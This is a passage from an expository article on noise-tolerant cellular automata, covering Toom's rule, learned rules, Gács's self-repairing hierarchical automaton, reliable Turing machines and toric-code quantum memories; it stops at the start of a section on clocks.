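In Lake and Ro's simulations, the synchronous R code keeps its bit until noise overwrites about 15% of updates. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5.3% for Toom's rule, because an overwritten cell may receive the correct value by chance.

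Under squeezing, a complete column of 1s around a torus has no northern or southern end for the AND steps to erode, and every OR step widens it. One such column reverses the whole memory without any further faults, whereas a complete wrong row under Toom's rule persists without spreading. Lake and Ro still expect the lifetime to grow exponentially with the side of the grid, because noise must corrupt a number of cells proportional to the side to start such a column. Their simulations are consistent with this.

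Gács recalls that one of Toom's first stable rules, from the early 1970s, also squeezed islands into thinner and thinner stripes, horizontal for one value and vertical for the other. Toom's rule later became better known.

### Rules found by training

There are 2⁵¹² two-state rules that read a 3 by 3 block, far too many to try, and a random one almost certainly won't work as a memory. Pajouheshgar and colleagues searched this space with neural cellular automata. They used a small neural network as the rule, with real numbers as cell states, and trained it by gradient descent to erase large islands under noise. They then rounded the result to an ordinary two-state rule.

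Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced memories that appeared robust in simulation. None of these 37 rules was a majority vote, and none treated 0 and 1 alike. All but six were monotone, so Toom's criterion can be used to check those. Most of the failed runs produced rules close to a symmetric majority vote, which cannot move a straight edge.

One of the learned rules, labelled C, squeezes islands at an oblique angle. With synchronous updates, it withstands a fault rate of about 9% if the faults all write one value and 11% if they all write the other. That is nearly twice the simulated limit for Toom's rule under the same kind of noise.

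The researchers also damaged the rules themselves by flipping randomly chosen outputs. Each rule of this type is a table of 512 outputs, one for each pattern in the block. For three of the memories they studied, including C, it took about 50 flips before the altered rule had less than an even chance of shrinking both kinds of island.

Toom's theorem does not cover the six rules that are not monotone. One of them, the automaton whose memory depends on noise, is a memory even though it is not an eroder. It is not an eroder because, without noise, small islands of one value stay frozen in the other forever. Under unbiased noise, the islands join up and take over the grid. But a moderate amount of noise biased against them breaks them up, and the rule then keeps its bit.

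## How does Gács's one-dimensional automaton repair itself?

On a line, nearby states do not show a cell which side of an island's boundary is wrong, so a memory needs some long-range organisation. Boris Tsirelson had built such a one-dimensional memory, but it used three kinds of component, arranged in space and time by a fixed plan that faults could not alter. In 1986, Gács built one with identical cells and a single rule, starting from ideas in an informal paper by Kurdyumov. His automaton stores the organisation in the states of the cells, where faults can damage it as easily as the data, so most of the construction is for repairing it.

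### Colonies

The automaton divides the line into colonies, which are blocks of Q neighbouring cells. Each cell's state is a string of bits, split into fields. The address field holds the cell's position in its colony, from 0 to Q − 1. The age field counts the steps of the colony's work period from 0 to U − 1 and then starts again. These two fields let cells with the same rule do different things. For example, the rule can tell every cell with an address below Q/2 to copy a field from its left neighbour while the age is between 40 and 60. The same field in neighbouring cells forms a track.

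Gács notes that a colony achieves little more than a vote among three neighbours if it only stores one bit Q times and takes a majority vote once per work period. If faults flip the bit in more than half of a colony's cells, the colony keeps the wrong value from then on. The neighbouring colonies probably still hold the right value, but the colonies must cooperate to use it.

Gács therefore makes each colony of cells in the physical automaton, M₁, behave like one cell of a larger, simulated automaton, M₂. During a work period, a colony computes the next state of its M₂ cell and uses the result to correct its own M₁ cells.

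### One work period

As a small example, suppose an M₂ cell has four bits, and each bit of its next state is the majority of the corresponding bits in the cell and its two neighbours. A colony of twelve M₁ cells stores the four bits three times on its info track. If the cell is in state 1011 and its neighbours are in states 0011 and 0110, its next state should be 0011.

The work period has three identical rounds. In Gács's lectures, each round runs as follows:

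1. The colony takes a majority vote among the three copies on its info track and writes the result on a work track.
2. Mail tracks bring in the states of the two neighbouring colonies, moving them one cell per step.
3. The colony computes the new state on the work track.
4. It writes three copies of the new state on a hold track, using a different hold track in each round.

After the third round, every cell replaces its info bit with the majority of its three hold bits. Until then the program does not change the info track, so errors made while computing cannot spread to it. The cells also idle for a few steps between stages so that a short burst of faults affects only one stage.

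Suppose a fault hits the cell at address 6 during the second round and spoils the computation:

```
address            0 1 2 3   4 5 6 7   8 9 10 11
info, start        1 0 1 1   1 0 1 1   1 0 1  1
hold, round 1      0 0 1 1   0 0 0 1   0 0 1  1
hold, round 2      1 1 0 0   1 1 0 0   1 1 0  0
hold, round 3      0 0 1 1   0 0 1 1   0 0 1  1
info, end          0 0 1 1   0 0 0 1   0 0 1  1
```

The second round produces 1100 instead of 0011. The fault also flips two other bits of cell 6: its info bit and the bit it had saved in the first round. The third round still gives the right result because the first and third copies outvote the wrong info bit. The final vote corrects every cell except cell 6, where two of the three hold bits are wrong. If no fault occurs in the next work period, majority voting corrects cell 6 as well, leaving all twelve cells correct.

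With three copies, each damaged work period must be followed by a clean one. If cell 10 failed in the next period, two of the three copies of the third bit could be wrong. Gács's 1986 automaton stores five copies, so one old error and one new fault still leave three correct. Gács remarked that three copies would be enough but five made the proofs a little easier.

### Colonies of colonies

Two separate faults in one work period can still give an M₂ cell the wrong state, so M₂ is also a faulty automaton, although its faults are rarer. Its cells have their own address, age and info fields, and they form colonies that simulate the cells of a third automaton, M₃. The hierarchy continues without end. Gács calls such a sequence of automata and simulations an amplifier. Çapuni and Gács describe the same hierarchy in their Turing machine, where only M₁ is hardware and the other machines exist only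 in simulation.

An M₁ cell has finitely many states, so it cannot store its position at every level. Gács gives an example with 12-bit cells in colonies of 31. Each cell uses five bits for its address and one for information, and the information bits of the first twelve cells encode the state of an M₂ cell. Five of those twelve bits are the M₂ cell's address in its own colony. Suppose a cell has address 8 and its colony represents an M₂ cell with address 17. The cell's state contains the number 8 but at most one bit of the number 17, and other cells store the rest.

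Corrections travel down the hierarchy. If faults reverse the information in an entire M₁ colony, the single M₂ cell it simulates has the wrong state. During its work period, the M₂ colony containing that cell outvotes it and corrects its state. The M₁ colony then writes the corrected state into its cells. This takes much longer than an ordinary repair because one step of M₂ takes U steps of M₁.

### The error recursion

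An M₂ cell is damaged only if the damage in its recent surroundings is too spread out to fit into one small rectangle of space and time. A single small burst is therefore not enough, whatever states the adversary puts in those cells, and at least two separate bursts are needed.

A colony of Q cells makes QU updates in a work period of U steps. There are fewer than (QU)² pairs of updates at which two faults could occur, and each pair has a probability of at most ε². The fault rate εₖ at level k therefore follows approximately

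εₖ₊₁ = c εₖ², with c = (QU)².

Multiplying both sides by c gives cεₖ₊₁ = (cεₖ)². The fault rate falls from level to level if cε is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. For Q = 100 and U = 1,000, c is 10¹⁰. Starting from ε = 10⁻¹² gives:

| Level | M₁ cells per cell | M₁ steps per step | Fault probability per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
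| 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| 5 | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10⁻⁴² |

The first step up improves the rate only a hundredfold, because the factor c cancels most of the gain from squaring. At level 4, a computation with 10¹⁸ updates would have a total risk of about 10⁻⁸. But if ε were 10⁻⁹, the next three levels would have rates of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², so each level would be less reliable than the one below it.

These figures leave out pairs of faults in neighbouring colonies and earlier work periods, which increase c by a constant factor. Real colonies also have to be much larger than 100 cells. In his lectures, Gács lets the scales grow faster from level to level and proves that the probability of finding noise of level k near a given point is below 2ε · 2^(−1.5ᵏ). The 1.5 would be 2 if the probability simply squared at each level, but it is lower because there are many possible pairs of faults.

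### Why voting is not enough

The recursion assumes that a colony is still a colony after the faults. If faults wipe out the addresses and ages of all its cells, there is no M₂ cell left in that place, and a vote among copies of its state cannot bring it back. The faults may even replace it with something that looks healthy from nearby, which reminded Gács of viruses and cancer. He distinguishes four kinds of disruption:

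- Faults change the information that a colony stores.
- They damage addresses or ages in a way that neighbouring cells can detect.
- They change the program that tells a colony which automaton to simulate.
- They create a structure in which every cell fits its neighbours but the colony is in the wrong place.

Repetition and voting correct the changed information. Other error-correcting codes can do this with fewer extra symbols. With the Reed–Solomon code that Gács uses, 2t extra symbols are enough to correct any t wrong ones. The other three disruptions need different remedies.

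### Destroying and rebuilding

Two neighbouring cells are consistent if they have the same age and consecutive addresses, with address 0 following Q − 1. A cell can also be dead, meaning that it belongs to no colony. Two rules repair bursts of up to r cells:

- Purge kills the cells of any consistent run shorter than r.
- Heal revives a dead cell beside a sufficiently long live run, giving it the age and address that fit. If there are live cells on both sides, they must also be consistent with each other.

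Here the rules repair the addresses in part of a colony, with r = 3 and dots for dead cells:

```
before the burst   12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19
after the burst    12 13 14 40 41 17 18 19
after Purge        12 13 14  .  . 17 18 19
after Heal         12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19
```

Cells 40 and 41 are consistent with each other, but their run is too short to survive. Every cell keeps two counters that measure how far its run extends to the left and to the right, up to a maximum of r. It updates each counter from the neighbor on that side. The two rules restore a consistent structure within 3r steps and leave the information outside the burst unchanged. The revived cells have lost their information, which the colony restores by voting.

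In the 1986 version, Purge removes runs of up to about w² cells and Heal closes gaps of up to about w³, where w is a large constant. The program repeats the whole Purge procedure after every step of its other work.

Larger damage can leave part of a colony beside a gap that Heal cannot close. A third rule, Decay, then removes that part. It slowly kills cells that have stayed inconsistent with a neighbour in their own colony, so the gap widens until it reaches the colony's boundary. This destroys correct cells too, but a partial colony can't simulate an M₂ cell and would block the creation of a new colony.

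A fourth rule, Grow, rebuilds the colony from a neighbour. An intact colony extends an arm of consistent cells into the empty space. If the arm reaches full colony length in time, it becomes a colony. Otherwise, its cells are erased. The new colony lacks the old one's data. M₂'s own Heal rule gives the new M₂ cell its address and age, and the vote in its M₂ colony restores its information.

Rules that kill cells and rules that revive them could work against each other. Gács mostly prevents this by running them at different speeds. Purge and Heal are fast but have a short range. Decay and Grow are slow, and Grow runs during only part of the work period.

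Repair can still fail if a colony in the wrong place is growing a new neighbour when a burst hits the edge of a good colony, because the growing arm can then take over the damaged cells. One solution is to let Heal kill growing cells that are in its way. Another is to make the arm advance 2c steps and retreat c steps, for some constant c, which gives the good colony time to heal.

### A program that faults cannot change

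Gács makes the simulation of M₂ part of M₁'s own rule, which transient faults cannot change. If each colony instead followed a written copy of M₂'s rule, faults could change the copy, and the colony would simulate the wrong automaton from then on. Voting on the results of the three rounds would not help, because all three would use the same wrong program.

M₂ then has to simulate M₃ in the same way, and so on through every level. This can't be done by storing a table of all possible transitions. If M₂ has s states, its table has s³ entries, one for each combination of a cell and its two neighbours (about 7 × 10¹⁰ entries for 12-bit cells). A colony that holds the table needs more than s³ cells, so each cell needs more than s³ states to store its address. M₁ would then need more states than M₂, M₂ more than M₃, and so on, so no M₁ with finitely many states could support infinitely many levels.

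Gács instead writes the rules as a short string R in a simple programming language. Rules such as Purge and Heal become conditional assignments to fields, and a parameter k adapts the program to each level. A special instruction writes one bit of R onto the work track, at the position given by an index field. A colony of Mₖ cells uses it to compute the next state of an Mₖ₊₁ cell:

1. The colony writes a fixed interpreter program onto its work track.
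2. It uses the special instruction to write out R, bit by bit.
3. It adds the number k + 1 and the present states of the Mₖ₊₁ cell and its two neighbours.
4. A universal automaton on the work track runs the interpreter, which applies the rules in R to those states.

The colony writes the program afresh each time, so whatever earlier faults left on the work track doesn't matter. The simulated cell also follows R, including the special instruction, so colonies of these cells can simulate the next level in the same way.

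This is not circular, because R contains only the name of the special instruction, not a complete copy of itself. When the interpreter reaches the instruction, it looks up the required bit in the copy of R on the work track. Çapuni and Gács relate the method to Kleene's fixed-point theorem, which shows that a program can use its own text.

The automaton remains universal even though this program is fixed. Besides simulating the next level, each automaton in the hierarchy can run a universal automaton that takes a user's program as data. The user's program is part of the stored information, so the error-correcting code protects it.

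### Legalising misplaced colonies

Suppose colonies of 100 cells start at positions 0, 100, 200 and 300. Faults erase the two in the middle and put a complete colony at position 150:

```
before:  [  0– 99][100–199][200–299][300–399]
after:   [  0– 99]  gap  [150–249]  gap  [300–399]
```

The addresses and ages inside the misplaced colony are consistent, so Purge and Decay do not affect it. The gaps on either side are only 50 cells wide, too narrow for a new colony. A cell at the edge of a gap does not have enough information to determine which of the two colonies is misplaced. *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021) also names errors that look like a valid simulation structure as one of the main difficulties of the construction.

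Gács solves this by extending the definition of M₂ to allow cells at irregular positions, with gaps between them. The misplaced colony then simulates a legal M₂ cell at position 150. M₂ has its own Purge rule, which kills this cell because it does not form a long enough run with its neighbours.

When the simulated cell dies, the colony's 100 physical cells must die too. In each of the three rounds of the work period, the colony computes whether the simulated cell should die and records the answer in every physical cell. If a majority of the three answers are yes, the colony dies. The neighbouring colonies can then grow into the empty space, which has room for two correctly placed colonies.

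For this to work, a colony has to keep running its program even when it has no properly placed neighbours. Colonies separated by a gap can communicate by extending arms of cells toward each other. If their work periods are out of step, a colony may receive either of two successive states of its neighbour, and the definition of M₂ allows for both. The irregular positions occur only in the simulated automata, and M₁ remains an ordinary cellular automaton.

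### Recovering from arbitrary debris

On an infinite line, random faults eventually fill stretches of any length with any pattern. A damaged stretch may contain partial colonies, colonies at different stages of their work period, and misplaced colonies that simulate misplaced colonies at the next level. The repair therefore can't depend on the length or content of the damaged stretch.

Computer scientists call this kind of recovery self-stabilisation. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1974 for systems that reach a legitimate state from any starting state and then stay in legitimate states. One of his examples is a ring of machines in which only one machine at a time should have permission to act. If a disturbance gives permission to several, the extra permissions eventually disappear.

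Gács's cells all follow the same rule, and they repair old damage while new faults occur. Dijkstra's definition of self-stabilization instead concerns what happens after the disturbance has ended, and one machine in his ring follows a different rule from the rest. The infinite line is never entirely free of damage, so recovery has to be local. Colonies near a given place become orderly again if no large burst has occurred there recently.

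A memory also needs the right information as well as a legitimate structure, because every colony in a row can be perfectly formed and still store the wrong bit. Self-stabilisation gives the higher levels working colonies, and these levels then restore the information.

Gács proves recovery one level at a time. Let Tₖ be the number of M₁ steps in one step of Mₖ. Assume that the cells of Mₖ follow their rules again within about 3Tₖ steps of a large burst. It remains to show that they form proper colonies, because the simulation of Mₖ₊₁ depends on those colonies:

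1. Choose a live cell and trace it back in time through its own earlier states and the consistent neighbours from which it could have come.
2. If the path never reached a full colony, it would run into a gap that Decay had opened. Such a gap keeps widening to the colony's boundary, so the path could not have got past it.
3. The path must therefore lead to a full colony. Following this colony forward in time shows that the chosen cell belongs to it or to an arm that it is growing.
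4. Full colonies simulate Mₖ₊₁ cells properly within about 3Tₖ₊₁ steps, and the argument continues at the next level.

This argument still holds if isolated new bursts occur, because the path can go around them. Larger debris takes longer to clear because recovery has to reach a higher level. With the sizes in the table, colonies of M₃ cells need a few billion steps before they simulate M₄ cells properly again.

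### Remembering one bit forever

With his first theorem of 1986, Gács disproved the positive rates conjecture by showing that some automaton on an infinite line can store one bit forever. It has two fault-free histories that differ in every cell at every time. If it starts in either one, the probability that a given cell is in error goes to zero as the fault rate does, uniformly over all cells and times.

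In the version from 2001, every level has a field for the bit, and each colony copies the bit of its simulated cell into all its members. An observer can therefore read the bit from a single M₁ cell, without decoding the hierarchy. Gács proves that this cell is right with probability above 2/3:

1. At time t, the chosen M₁ cell belongs to a colony that simulates an M₂ cell, which belongs to a colony that simulates an M₃ cell, and so on.
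2. Go up to the first level n at which a single step lasts more than 3t steps of M₁. At that level, less than a third of a step has passed since the start. The cell still has its original bit, except with a small probability εₙ.
3. At each lower level k, the cell has the same bit as the one above it, except with another small probability δₖ.
4. The chosen M₁ cell is therefore wrong with probability at most εₙ + δ₁ + … + δₙ₋₁.

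The construction keeps εₙ below 1/6 and the sum of all the δₖ below 1/6, so the total stays below 1/3. A later time only requires starting from a higher level, and the probabilities fall so fast that even their infinite sum is small.

The theorem holds against every ε-bounded adversary if ε is small enough, and the 1986 theorem also holds for the looser variant of ε-bounded faults. The repair rules have to work whatever states a burst contains, so the proof needs no assumptions about which states the adversary writes.

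### Storing a whole line

The second kind of theorem concerns a finite ring of N cells that stores one symbol in each cell. The starting configuration encodes the symbols together with the hierarchy. At time t, the probability that any given symbol is wrong is less than

d₁ε + t · ε^h(N), where h(N) = N^(c / log log N).

Here d₁ and c are positive constants, and logarithms are to base 2. The first term covers recent faults that the automaton has not yet repaired. The second term covers damage too large for the highest level that fits on the ring. The second term becomes large only after about (1/ε)^h(N) steps, so the guaranteed storage time grows without limit as the ring gets longer. This bound also holds against any ε-bounded adversary.

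The theorem does not give a value for c. If c were 1, h would be 16 for a ring of 65,536 cells and about 84 for a ring of 4.3 billion. At ε = 10⁻¹², the shorter ring would be safe from large damage for roughly 10¹⁹² steps. Because h grows faster than any power of log N but slower than any power of N, the guaranteed time falls short of the exponential limit for every finite noisy grid. Gács wrote that the relaxation times of all known automata seemed either to stay bounded or to grow exponentially, and he expected his method to produce examples in between.

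The form of h follows from the colony sizes. Storing N symbols in N cells leaves limited room in each cell for extra information. All levels must fit their extra information into this room, so the share used by each level must shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite, and smaller shares require larger colonies. If the colony size grows as a power of the level number, log N / log log N levels fit on the ring, up to a constant factor. Judging from the error recursion, the exponent of ε doubles at each level, and after that many doublings it has the form of h(N).

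### Running any computation

A computation runs reliably at a level where faults are so rare that none is likely to occur before it ends. The lower levels continue to repair themselves. Longer computations need more levels, but the number grows very slowly, and log log t plus a constant is enough for t steps.

Gács's 1986 theorem already covers every computation that a cellular automaton can perform. For any desired probability of success below 1, the number of cells and the number of steps each grow by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the computation's size, which is its number of cells times its number of steps. An observer has to decode the result.

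The 2001 theorem makes the cost in space a constant factor, because large simulated cells can store much more data than small ones. It also makes the result readable directly from the right M₁ cells, each of which is wrong with probability less than d₁ε, however long the computation was. Reading too early may show an undefined symbol, but the result remains available later. A computation of t steps takes

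t · (c₁ log t)^(5 log log log t)

steps on the faulty automaton, where c₁ is another constant. The extra factor eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of t, but it can be enormous for practical sizes. With c₁ = 1, a computation of 65,536 steps would take about 10¹² times as long as on a fault-free machine. In two dimensions, where Toom's rule simplifies the repairs, Gács reports a factor only slightly larger than the square of the logarithm of the computation's size.

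The theorem requires an upper bound on the computation's length before it starts, because the bound determines the level. Gács also describes a computation that avoids this requirement by starting at a level set only by the input's length and moving up one level at fixed points in its progress. He chooses these points so that the cells in use are unlikely to fail before the next move.

### Starting from a uniform line

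All these theorems assume an initial configuration that already contains the hierarchy. This is reasonable when the configuration must also encode a large input, but less natural when every cell should store the same short string. In his 2001 paper, Gács therefore adds self-organisation, in which every cell starts in the same state and the hierarchy forms by itself.

At first there are no cells at level M₂ or higher. M₁ cells gradually form colonies, which begin at random places. These colonies simulate M₂ cells, which form colonies in turn. At any time the line consists of islands organised up to different levels, and these levels generally rise with time.

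On an infinite line, the probability that a given cell shows the wrong string at time t is less than a constant times

ε + min(t²ε, t^(−0.4)).

Early on, the minimum is t²ε, which is small because few faults have had time to occur. Later, it is t^(−0.4), which bounds the probability that the local organisation has not yet reached the level it needs. The bound is weakest when the two expressions are equal. For ε = 10⁻¹², this happens at about 100,000 steps, when both are 1%. By 10¹⁰ steps, the minimum has fallen to 0.01%, and it continues to fall toward zero.

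The self-organisation theorem, which Gács proves for cells without a common clock, also limits how far the adversary can bias the cells' coin tosses. Each cell tosses a coin whenever it changes state, because the cells need random bits to choose where colonies begin. The adversary can raise the probability of either outcome to at most 1/2 + ε. In the theorems that start with a complete hierarchy, the cells don't need to toss coins.

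## Has Gács's construction been checked, simplified or extended?

Few people have worked through Gács's proof that a line of faulty cells can store a bit forever. The version he published in 2001 fills 223 pages of the *Journal of Statistical Physics*. 行田 recalls in *Gacs' Cellular Automata* that most researchers had been wondering how to prove the positive rates conjecture, and that the article refuting it caused a stir partly because of its length.

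At least two mathematicians examined the article before it appeared. In the acknowledgements, Gács thanks Robert Solovay for reading parts of it and finding "important errors", but does not describe them. Lawrence Gray, whose theorems had supported the conjecture in special cases, was a referee. He told Gács this, discussed the article with him in detail, and published a reader's guide of about 40 pages alongside it.

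Marsan and colleagues, whose theorem depends on Gács's, list four accounts of the result: the 1986 paper, the 2001 article, Gray's guide and an expanded preprint that Gács revised in January 2024. None of these is a computer-checked proof. In November 2026, *Ergodicity without monotonicity* still referred readers to Gács's papers and Gray's guide. Confidence in the theorem therefore depends on a few careful readers and on later proofs that use the same method in easier settings.

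### How large is the automaton?

The theorem guarantees that the automaton works below some positive fault rate, but gives no figure for it. Estimates of the number of states per cell are also vague. Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lake (2024), in *A local automaton for the 2D toric code*, put it between 2²⁴ and 2⁴⁰⁰, so each cell would hold between 24 and 400 bits, compared with one bit under Toom's rule.

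In *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024) ran part of the simplified version in Gray's guide. Each of their cells has 293 bits and reads five neighbours on either side. A colony has 271 cells and a work period of 34,688 steps. They implemented the rules that repair addresses and ages by majority vote, but not the simulation of a higher level.

In one experiment, noise overwrote cells with random bits for 500 steps and then stopped:

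- When noise hit 5% of cells per step, the vote nearly always repaired a damaged cell in one step.
- At 50%, damaged regions grew for a while, then drifted to the right and disappeared after the noise stopped.
- At 60% or more, the original state did not return. In some runs the addresses ended up in the right order but shifted along the line. Every cell then fitted its neighbours, so the local rules had nothing left to correct.

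These percentages are not fault rates that the full automaton could tolerate. The noise lasted for only 1.4% of one work period, but a memory has to survive noise that never stops. The simulated rules also restore only the colony structure, and recovering the stored information requires the higher levels.

While programming the rules, Masumori and colleagues reported three errors in Gray's guide. The first is a formula that uses only the difference between two positions, which a cell knows, although it seems to require the cell's absolute position. Their replacement gives the same result. The second is a real circularity, because the new age depends on a flag that depends on the new age. They removed it by computing the flag from the old age. The third is more serious, because one rule of the higher-level simulation reads a cell that may be hundreds of places away. They saw no easy repair,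 but noted that Gács's own version avoids the problem by using only a cell and its two neighbours. None of the three affects Gács's proof.

### Is there a simpler rule on a line?

Nobody has proved that any simple one-dimensional rule preserves a bit under noise. Gray proved in 1982 that monotone two-state rules with nearest-neighbour interactions lose the bit when cells update at random times, and Gács credits Gray with a 1987 proof for synchronous updates.

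Even for some non-monotone rules with two states and two inputs, it is still unknown whether they forget their initial state, according to *Exact structure and metastability in a probabilistic cellular automaton* (2026). The paper studies a family of noisy one-dimensional rules that lies between four deterministic rules, including the three-cell majority. Its calculations suggest that the noisy rules forget, since in most of the cases examined the time a ring needs to forget stays bounded or grows at most logarithmically with its length. The paper does not prove this for the infinite line.

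*Ergodicity without monotonicity* considers two-state cells that update at random moments and read only their right-hand neighbour. It proves that many of these systems eventually lose all trace of their initial state. It leaves the question open for some noisy versions of the East model, where a cell can normally change only if its neighbour on one side is in a particular state. The conjecture is that they all lose it.

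These results do not rule out a simple one-dimensional memory whose cells have more states or more neighbours. Balasubramanian and colleagues ask whether every low-dimensional local memory needs a hierarchy, and know of no proof either way.

### Tsirelson's hierarchy in the wiring

A one-dimensional hierarchy is much simpler if faults cannot damage its plan. In Tsirelson's earlier memory, that plan is a fixed timetable of operations. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe this memory with three operations on a row of bits: leave a bit alone, swap two neighbours, or replace three neighbouring bits with three copies of their majority.

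One majority vote corrects a single wrong bit in a block of three. If a whole block is wrong, the vote has to compare it with two other blocks. Swaps make this possible by bringing corresponding bits together:

```
three blocks, the last one wrong     1 1 1   1 1 1   0 0 0
after swapping                       1 1 0   1 1 0   1 1 0
after voting                         1 1 1   1 1 1   1 1 1
after swapping back                  1 1 1   1 1 1   1 1 1
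```

In the timetable, this whole procedure serves as a vote among three large bits and is then used to build a vote among 27 bits, then 81, and so on. Smaller votes between stages correct faults that occur along the way.

A row of L = 3ⁿ bits has n levels. An operation at one level fails only if at least two operations at the level below fail, so it takes about 2ⁿ faults to lose the stored bit. Since 2ⁿ equals L to the power 0.63, the probability of losing the bit within T rounds is at most

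T · exp(−αL^0.63)

for some positive constant α, if the fault rate is low enough. A row of 59,049 bits has ten levels, so about a thousand suitably placed faults are needed to defeat it. The proof is short because the timetable never needs repair.

### Reliable Turing machines

A Turing machine whose tape is a closed loop can compute reliably by simulating a reliable cellular automaton. The head always moves right, and each trip around the loop carries out one step of the automaton. But the length of the loop fixes the amount of memory in advance. On an ordinary tape the head has to turn around, and faults can make it turn in the wrong place. Çapuni and Gács found no way to protect the turns without building a new hierarchy.

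Their machine for isolated bursts provides one level of it. As in Gács's automaton, each colony represents one simulated cell, and a majority vote decides among three computations of the next step. The head does this by sweeping over a colony and its neighbour, repeatedly turning back to check that the addresses and other control fields are consistent. If bursts last one step, the head needs 62 steps to advance 18 cells. When the machine finds an inconsistency, it switches to a recovery mode. For a fixed burst length, it is slower than the fault-free machine by only a constant factor.

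The reliable machine of 2021 stacks such levels to withstand random faults in the head's operation. A large burst can wreck several colonies at once, which the repair just described cannot fix. Çapuni and Gács therefore added a mechanism that restores the colony structure over a longer stretch of tape, so that the higher levels can restore the information.

Like one version of Gács's automaton, this machine moves an unfinished computation up a level after a certain number of steps, so it does not need to know in advance how long the computation will take. Suppose the fault-free machine writes its answer, a single symbol, at time t. The reliable machine then shows the right answer, with an error probability of order ε, at any time after

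t · (log t)^(α log log t)

steps, where α is another constant. The slowdown eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of t, as it does for Gács's one-dimensional automaton. The input has to be encoded in blocks whose length is a power of the logarithm of the input's length.

### Two dimensions

In two dimensions, Toom's rule can repair much of the structure. Correct addresses differ from cell to cell, so each cell must adjust its neighbours' addresses before counting them as votes. For example, if rows are numbered from south to north, a cell whose northern neighbour has row number 18 counts that as a vote for 17. Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi protect both addresses and clocks this way in *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026). Damage to the addresses and clocks lies inside triangles that shrink at every fault-free step.

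Gács's own two-dimensional automaton, from 1989, needs only a constant factor more space than the fault-free computation, unlike his one-dimensional automaton of 1986.

Dünnweber and colleagues simplify the construction further by having every level of their automaton follow exactly the same rule and use blocks of the same size. This is possible only if a block is large enough to simulate one of its own cells. Larger blocks need cells with more bits, to store longer addresses and clocks, which makes the cells harder to simulate. But the number of bits grows only as a power of the logarithm of the block's width and work period, so a sufficiently large block can still simulate one of its cells.

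Dünnweber and colleagues designed their automaton for quantum data. They note that storing ordinary bits as repeated copies instead would give a simplified version of Gács's two-dimensional automaton. They suggest that similar ideas might also shorten the one-dimensional proof.

### A local automaton for the toric code

A quantum memory stores qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Measuring a qubit's value directly would disturb the stored state, so the repair rule has to rely on checks that reveal whether groups of qubits are consistent with each other but not what they store. Some classical rules already rely only on whether cells agree. Under Toom's rule, for example, a cell changes state exactly when it disagrees with both its northern and eastern neighbours.

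The toric code places qubits on the edges of an L × L grid on a torus. If errors flip a chain of neighbouring qubits, only the checks at the two ends of the chain fail. A local rule therefore has the same difficulty as on a line, where it can detect the ends of an island but not which side is wrong. For this reason, Balasubramanian and colleagues started from Tsirelson's memory rather than Toom's rule.

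They first rewrote its operations to use only checks. Flipping two bits if they disagree has the same effect as swapping them. Another operation flips a qubit when the checks at both ends of its edge fail, which makes both checks pass. They combined such operations into a 48-step repair procedure for a 3 by 3 patch of the grid, then repeated it on patches of 9 by 9, 27 by 27 and so on.

At a low enough noise rate, the stored state survives for a time exponential in a power of L. An exhaustive computer search, which is part of the proof, shows that the effect of a single failed operation disappears within six levels. The proof allows for up to 34 levels to guarantee that the noise rate falls from p to the order of p². A patch at level 34 would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ qubits wide. Early simulations suggest that two or three levels are enough, and that the memory tolerates a noise rate of at most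 about one in 10,000.

The hierarchy is built into the hardware, as in Tsirelson's memory. Each site needs a reliable, read-only list of instructions, whose length in bits grows with log L. Stacking toric codes in three dimensions removes the instructions' dependence on time, because the codes move through layers that each perform a fixed step. The instructions still vary from place to place within a layer.

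Dünnweber and colleagues removed the fixed plan altogether. Their two-dimensional quantum automaton applies the same local rule everywhere and at every step, and uses Gács's self-simulation to maintain the hierarchy. They prove that it preserves qubits below some positive noise rate, even if the noise is correlated in space and time. It can also run any quantum circuit, with an overhead in space and time that grows as a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. It is not known whether a similar automaton exists in one dimension.

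### From classical automata to quantum memories

In *Autonomous Quantum Memories from Classical Stochastic Processes* (October 2026), Drechsler, Oreg and Aharonov gave a general method for turning suitable classical automata into quantum memories. It applies to codes, such as the toric code, that detect bit flips and phase flips with separate checks. If the repair of each kind of error depends only on the checks for that kind, the errors of each kind evolve like an ordinary noisy automaton. If these two automata lose their stored bits with probabilities of at most q₁ and q₂, the qubit's error is at most q₁ + q₂.

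The classical automata must withstand what Drechsler and colleagues call stochastic-adversarial faults. Each site is open to corruption with probability p, and an adversary who knows the past but not the future chooses the errors. The model differs from Pippenger and McCann's only in that the adversary does not know the future. Gács's one-dimensional automaton withstands such faults if p is small enough, but the method does not apply to it directly because its rule depends on the cells' actual states.

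It does apply to a version of Toom's rule for the four-dimensional toric code. In that code, failed checks form closed loops around damaged regions, and the rule can shrink these loops. A classical theorem by Charlene Ahn already covered this rule, and Drechsler and colleagues used it to give the first rigorous proof that the corresponding quantum memory works under local noise. After m steps the memory's error is at most 2Cm · e^(−cL), where C and c are positive constants, so the storage time grows exponentially with L.

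Allowing for an adversary also helps when sites act at random moments instead of all together. Drechsler and colleagues divide time into cycles in which each site is meant to clear its registers, read the checks and record a decision, and then carry it out. Some sites miss a stage, and their behavior can then depend on earlier events in complicated ways. The proof treats these sites as ones the adversary may corrupt, which allows for anything they do. Misses are correlated only over short distances and within one cycle, so a slightly higher value of p accounts for them.

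The method covers random bit and phase flips but not every kind of quantum noise, and the cycles still need a shared clock. Drechsler and colleagues know of no rigorous proof for a quantum memory with one unchanging local rule and no clock, except for memories whose only noise comes from a heat bath. Dünnweber and colleagues outline a clock-free version of their automaton but leave its proof to future work.

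## What do these designs demand of physics?

Most of the reliable automata described so far need all their cells to switch at the same moment. They also overwrite wrong states at every step, which destroys information and so produces heat. A physical machine would have to keep the cells synchronized and remove the heat, and both become harder as the grid grows.

### A common clock

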